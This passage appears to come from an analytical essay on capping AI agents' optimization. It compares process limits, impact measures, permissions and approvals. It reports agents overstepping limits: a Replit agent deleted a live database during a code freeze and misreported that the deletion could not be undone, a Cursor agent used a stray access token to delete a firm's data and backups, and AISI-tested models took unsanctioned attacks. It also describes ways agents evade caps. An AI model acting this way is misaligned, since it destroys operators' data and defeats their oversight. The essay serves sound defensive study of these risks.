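A result can also look ordinary and still be harmful. The cloud agent might move customer records to storage that is $400 a month cheaper but that anyone with the link can read. The saving is unremarkable. Relative reachability gives a penalty of zero if the description of the account covers only where files are, because the agent can move the records back. But strangers may have copied them, and the measure can include that loss only if the description records who has read what. The plan also gives the agent no new options. All three limits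 would allow it, and so would most caps on tokens or steps.

An impact measure can sometimes account for delayed harm. Suppose the agent leaves the backups alone today but sets them to expire in 90 days, and a disk fails a year later. The measure doesn't have to predict the disk failure, because the company loses the ability to restore its data on day 90, but it does have to simulate that far ahead. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones. With one step per day and a discount factor of 0.99, the time after day 90 carries 40 percent of the weight. With a factor of 0.9, it carries less than 0.01 percent, so the penalty nearly disappears.

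### Reading, judging and gaming the limits

Measures of process and outcome have nearly opposite practical strengths.

| What the limit applies to | When the company can read it | What someone has to judge | How a plan can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, steps or drafts | During the run | Only where to set the limit | Move the work to subagents, other kinds of step or later runs |
| Score | Before the agent acts, if a price list or simulation gives the result | Which scores are ordinary | Split a large result between runs, or waste part of it |
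| Effect on the world | Before the agent acts, but only with a good simulation | The baseline, and what belongs in the description of the world | Cause harm that the description leaves out or that comes after the simulation ends |
| The agent's options | After many recorded runs | Which access the task requires | Exchange one kind of access for another, or work through people |

A process limit is appealing because a program can count tokens without any information about a run's effects, such as what happens to backups. For the same reason, the limit can't separate a harmless run from a harmful one with the same number of steps. An outcome limit can, but only if someone decides before the run what to compare and what to record. An agent that optimizes against the resulting measure will tend to find whatever those decisions left out.

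It is easy to overlook that several runs can together exceed a ceiling that applies to each run. A ceiling of $2,000 in savings per run blocks the deletion of all the backups, but two runs could each delete half of them and save $1,500. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the ceiling, because users may run it again when the bill is still high. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the combined savings of every agent with access to the account over a period, such as a month.

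It is also hard to tell from outcomes why an agent behaved well. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, an agent has to accept that it may be switched off on the way to its goal. A Qwen model scored about as high as possible on the hidden safety measure, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that switches it off for an object to collect and walked into it. A company that looked only at the result would have trusted the model for the wrong reason, and could have learned this only by reading the model's reasoning.

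A direct test may be more useful than any general measure of impact for harms the company can name. After each run, a program could try to restore last night's backup to a spare machine. If the test failed, the company would learn of the deletion within hours instead of a year later, and could still reverse it if deletions take effect only after a delay.

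## Whether any single measure tracks the danger

Each measure so far has failed on at least one case from the cloud account. A company might still accept a cap that worked most of the time. For a single number to do that, four premises have to hold, at least roughly:

1. An agent becomes more dangerous as it achieves more optimization.
2. Some quantity that a program can measure rises with optimization achieved.
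3. The relation between the two is the same for different models and tasks.
4. Limiting the quantity reduces the agent's work instead of moving it elsewhere.

If the relation between measured optimization and danger differs between models, the company can still use a cap but has to set it again for each one. If danger has little to do with optimization, no setting will help.

### Deletions that took no search

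Goodhart's law is the best reason to think that danger rises with optimization. For example, when the more capable cloud model compares 64 drafts instead of one, the risk of deleting the backups rises from 5 to 96 percent.

Two real deletions of company data seem to have involved no such search. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had been explicitly told not to make more changes without permission.

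An empty database was probably bad for whatever task the agent was working on. Nearly every default outcome would have been at least as good, so the deletion achieved close to 0 bits of optimization. The agent's explanations are weak evidence of what happened. It said the deletion could not be undone, and Lemkin apparently believed it, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that includes database changes.

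The other case closely resembles the invented one. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. In the founder's account, reported in Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted a storage volume to fix it. A single call to the cloud provider did all the damage. This was optimization of a sort, because the agent pursued a goal by means nobody expected, but apparently it just acted on a guess.

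Defenders of a cap can reply that it could help even if optimization isn't the only danger, just as speed limits save lives even though cars also crash at low speed. I see no flaw in this reply, but it narrows the premise to the claim that stronger optimization is more dangerous when everything else stays the same. That claim isn't always true, because one of the four possible effects of stronger selection is to improve the true result throughout.

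### Do errors become more random?

As agents take on longer tasks, their failures may have less to do with optimization. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same task many times. A model should fail the same way each time if it is pursuing the wrong goal, and in different ways if it is acting incoherently.

They separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

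error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for the share of the error that comes from variance, ranges from 0 when failures are perfectly consistent to 1 when they have no consistent direction.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters. They answered science, general-knowledge and safety questions, usually 30 times each. They also made 30 attempts at each of 500 software repairs, with each attempt limited to 250 messages and one hour.

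On every kind of task, errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, because models think longer about hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each science question and each software repair into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were substantially more random in the longer half, although the two halves had similar success rates. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4.

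Within the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became less random as model size increased, but errors on the hardest questions stayed about as random or became more so, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. They ran each network for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Bias fell faster with size than variance did, which means that larger networks improved more at aiming for the lowest point than at moving towards it consistently.

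Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may often resemble industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, a cap on optimization would target the less common danger.

The trouble with applying this to the cloud account is that "random" here means inconsistent between runs, while each run may still be purposeful. Suppose that a run scores 1 if the backups survive and 0 if the agent deletes them, which it does with probability p. The error is then p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the random share of the error is

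p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

With one draft, the more capable model deletes the backups in 5 percent of runs, and its error counts as 95 percent random, even though every deletion serves the same goal of lowering the bill. If the agent picks the largest saving from 16 drafts, the random share falls to 44 percent, and with 64 drafts it falls to 4 percent, because selection makes the failure consistent. Evidence that a model's errors are random now is therefore weak evidence that they will stay random when someone selects the best of many outputs.

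The tasks also had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe their models had no badly specified objective to exploit. They say that when a training objective is poorly specified, the resulting error could come to dominate as models improve, because better models reduce other kinds of error. A cap on optimization is meant for this situation. The language models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

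The paper does give a separate reason to limit long runs: they are less predictable. How to limit them is less clear. A hard limit removes the longest runs, but a lower reasoning budget may make errors slightly more random.

### What a long run means

The easiest premise to defend is that some measurable quantity rises with the optimization achieved. Choosing among more drafts adds bits of optimization, and agents with larger budgets usually get further, as AISI found when it raised its computing caps.

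These are averages, though, and a cap has to act on individual runs. A run can be long because someone gave the agent a generous budget, or because the agent got stuck. A larger budget generally brings more success, but in the *Hot Mess* experiments, attempts that used more tokens or actions than usual for the same task and budget were about as successful as the shorter ones.

Token counts don't distinguish productive runs from stuck ones. A fixed token limit could therefore stop many runs that have made no progress while letting efficient ones continue. This saves money and may prevent some accidents, but it doesn't limit the strongest optimizers.

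### Two models under one limit

A company could still use a measure whose relation to the danger changes between models if it could recalibrate for each model. For methods of the same kind, the change may even be small. In the 2022 experiments with reward models, answer quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for language models of two different sizes. A company that used one family of models for one type of work might find a similarly stable value.

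The same limit can allow very different behavior in different model families. Çağatan and Zhao gave several models 50 steps in Boat Race, a small grid where an agent earns reward for crossing arrows but is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow and back off, and scored 12.7 on the hidden measure of laps. With the same step limit, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed its laps and scored 48.4. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5-mini's score to 21.2, still less than half of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's. A larger token allowance did not help another Qwen model.

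In AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took the most severe unsanctioned actions in 29 percent of simulated runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 percent. Both models had a limit of 200 turns, and the researchers generally used maximum reasoning effort.

The models therefore had equal limits but may not have used equal resources. Souly and colleagues don't compare the two models' token use. The simulation could also go back and repair its own mistakes, which may have left the models different numbers of turns for the task. Some runs ended before the model got past an early stage, so both rates are lower bounds, and a longer test might have widened or narrowed the gap.

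The result also doesn't show that the newer model is more dangerous in general. Astra remarked more often that its surroundings might be simulated, which may account for part of the difference. OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own alignment tests, in which Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting. I wouldn't conclude that either result is wrong, because they come from different situations. A universal cap can't accommodate a relation that reverses between situations.

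An unnoticed limit on conversation length can also distort such comparisons. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a related evaluation with more models, Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the maximum conversation length. Its rate of unsanctioned actions might have been higher in a longer test, so the limit may explain part of its apparent restraint.

The most telling result from Souly and colleagues comes from only one model, Astra. They took ten scenarios that had provoked a lot of misconduct from it and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, with the same model and turn limit. A cap based on a measure that stayed the same would have missed most of this drop in danger.

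The relation between a measure and the danger drifts further as models improve from one generation to the next. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that GPT-6 Astra passed at a median cost of $429 per success and its successor at $168, while Sol never passed it.

### Where blocked work goes

The strongest defence of the last premise is that an agent can't escape the limit by delegating if the company counts all spending on the account, including spending by subagents and resumed sessions. A fixed total is also harder to get around than a limit on one part of the loop, such as reasoning tokens.

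Even a perfect count of resources doesn't control what the agent does with them. At PocketOS, the agent's credentials didn't work, so it looked for others. According to the founder, it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage, so the agent's workaround was more dangerous than the route that had been blocked.

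Something similar may have happened in the AISI simulations, which began after earlier attempts at the task had failed. In its written reasoning, Astra justified an out-of-scope attack partly by saying it was the only route left. None of these cases tested the effect of lowering a cap, but they suggest a risk in setting one too tight. If the honest method rarely finishes within the cap, the agent may have more reason to look for a shortcut, and shortcuts often need fewer tokens.

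### The measures compared

The table below applies the four tests of the opening section to each measure.

| Measure | Readable in time? | Higher for dangerous runs? | Comparable across models and tasks? | Does the work stay put? | Case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of optimization | Only after sampling many default plans | No | Only with a fixed default | Mostly | A harmless discount scores about as high as the deletion |
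| Reasoning tokens | Yes | No | No | No | The agent deletes the backups after 500 tokens |
| Steps and running time | Yes | No | No | No | 200 harmless readings against one deletion |
| Candidates searched | Yes, if drafts are separate | Yes, for a fixed model and a flawed scorer | No | No | The more capable model proposes the deletion in 1 first draft in 20 |
| Divergence from a base policy | If probabilities are available | No | Only with a fixed base policy | Partly | The deletion becomes 100 times as likely for 0.37 nats |
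| Planning horizon | Not in a finished model | For some harms | No | Partly | The deletion pays off on the next invoice |
| Extremity of the score | Often | Only if the harm raises the score | Across models, not tasks | No | Moving customer records to open storage saves an ordinary $400 |
| Effect on the world | With a good simulation | Often, if the description is complete | Only with the same description | Partly | Eradicating a disease is a huge change |
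| The agent's options | After many recorded runs | For some harms | No | Partly | The deletion leaves the agent with fewer options |

No single measure tracks the danger. The number of candidates comes closest among measures of process, and effect on the world comes closest among measures of outcome. But the number of candidates doesn't show how bad the worst one would be, and an impact measure doesn't show how likely the agent is to choose it. This suggests using more than one measure.

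### Several limits at once

Combined limits are ordinary engineering practice, and AISI's testing framework and Anthropic's agent kit support them. Their main benefit is that one limit can block a way around another. If a company caps steps as well as reasoning tokens, an agent can't freely replace reasoning with tool calls.

The cost is that every extra limit stops some harmless runs. Suppose that each of five limits stops 4 percent of them, independently of the others. Together they stop

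1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18 percent.

A company might accept this if each limit also caught dangerous runs that the others missed. If each of the five limits independently missed half of the dangerous runs, only 1 in 32 would get past all five. But process limits tend to miss the same runs, and the quick deletion passes all five limits. Adding more limits of the same kind mostly makes the agent less useful.

A limit on drafts works better with a rule about agreement among them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error in proportion to the number of answers and left the systematic part unchanged. They note that this is impractical for actions, because an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. It is practical for plans, though, because the agent hasn't carried them out yet.

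Take three drafts from the more capable cloud model. If the agent picks the largest saving, it deletes the backups 14 percent of the time. If at least two of the three drafts must contain the deletion before it can go ahead, the risk is

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent.

The rule also makes original plans less likely to go ahead, even harmless ones. The discount that the first model proposes once in 1,000 drafts would get through about three times in a million. And if training or a new prompt made the deletion the model's usual plan, requiring drafts to agree would make the deletion more likely to go ahead.

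### Limits tied to permissions and stakes

A company can also base the strength of the limit on what the agent can damage. Souly and colleagues argue for defences of this kind, such as isolating agents from real systems and monitoring them, because they don't trust the model's restraint to be enough. The founder of PocketOS complained that the deletion required no confirmation and that the token was not confined to one environment.

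The arithmetic is better than for several process limits, because search and stakes enter as separate factors:

expected loss = chance of a harmful action × loss if it happens.

If a deletion costs the company $100,000, the expected loss with the more capable model and 64 drafts is about $96,000. Cutting the drafts to one reduces it to $5,000. The company could also delay deletions for 30 days. If an engineer notices and reverses nine out of ten in that time, the expected loss with 64 drafts is about $9,600. Doing both reduces it to $500. The two reductions multiply because the delay is equally effective however many drafts the model writes.

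Permissions can go further and reduce the chance of a particular action to zero. The company can let an agent with read-only access to the account compare any number of plans, because a person has to carry them out. But the company then loses most of the convenience of having an agent, and unrestricted search may send that person many proposals to delete the backups. Ranking only the plans that the agent is allowed to carry out would help, because the best permitted saving would then come first.

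As a middle course, the company could give the agent a credential that can switch off machines but can't touch storage. The company would give up the savings from cheaper storage, and the agent could still do harm within its permissions, such as by switching off a machine that runs the payroll once a month and looks idle the rest of the time.

These limits work only if software enforces them. Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction, so his agent could still change the database. The PocketOS token was created for a narrow purpose but carried broad permissions. In the AISI simulations, the added sentence about scope prevented most but not all severe actions. Instructions are useful because they make an agent less likely to try something, but removing the permission makes the attempt fail.

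Approvals need the same care. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misconduct, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs. A company should therefore have the tool refuse an irreversible call until a named person approves it, instead of leaving the agent to interpret a reply. If 0.8 percent of calls are irreversible and each approval takes five minutes, a job of 200 calls waits about eight minutes on average, though a job run at night may have to wait until morning.

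Stakes can also depend on the model. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models that cross its critical threshold for cyber capability, and it names two dangers they should cover, misuse by attackers and unauthorized action by the model. These restrictions tighten with the damage a model could do, although they don't cap optimization. They have the same weakness as any threshold, because a model just below it gets lighter safeguards, and a weak model with an administrator's password may do more harm than a strong one without it.

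### A profile instead of a number

The last alternative is to record several measurements for each run and keep them separate. Researchers already describe models this way. McFadyen and colleagues kept reach, token use and consistency separate, and Hägele and colleagues did the same with the size of an error and its randomness. Both groups used these measurements to describe models, so using them to limit agents is a suggestion that still needs testing.

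For the cloud account, a profile might record tokens, steps, drafts, the predicted saving, the number of irreversible actions and any new access. It would distinguish the check of 200 machines, which uses many tokens and steps but takes no irreversible actions, from the quick deletion, which uses few tokens and steps but takes at least one irreversible action.

A program still has to decide whether to stop the run. If it uses a weighted sum of the measurements, the profile becomes a single number again, and someone has to choose the weights. An agent could also offset an irreversible action by using few tokens. Separate rules avoid this. For example, one rule could require review of any irreversible action, and another could require review of an unusually large saving found after very little reasoning.

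Reviews would outnumber real problems. Suppose that a set of rules flags 90 percent of dangerous runs and 1 percent of safe ones. If 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, as with the first cloud model's unselected plans, only about 1 alert in 12 is real. If 1 in 20 is dangerous, as with the more capable model, about 5 alerts in 6 are real. The rules would seem like a nuisance with the first model, and staff who had learned to click through its alerts might do the same with the second, where most alerts are real.

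A profile also misses anything that none of its entries measure. For example, moving customer records to open storage would still look ordinary unless an entry recorded who can read a file.
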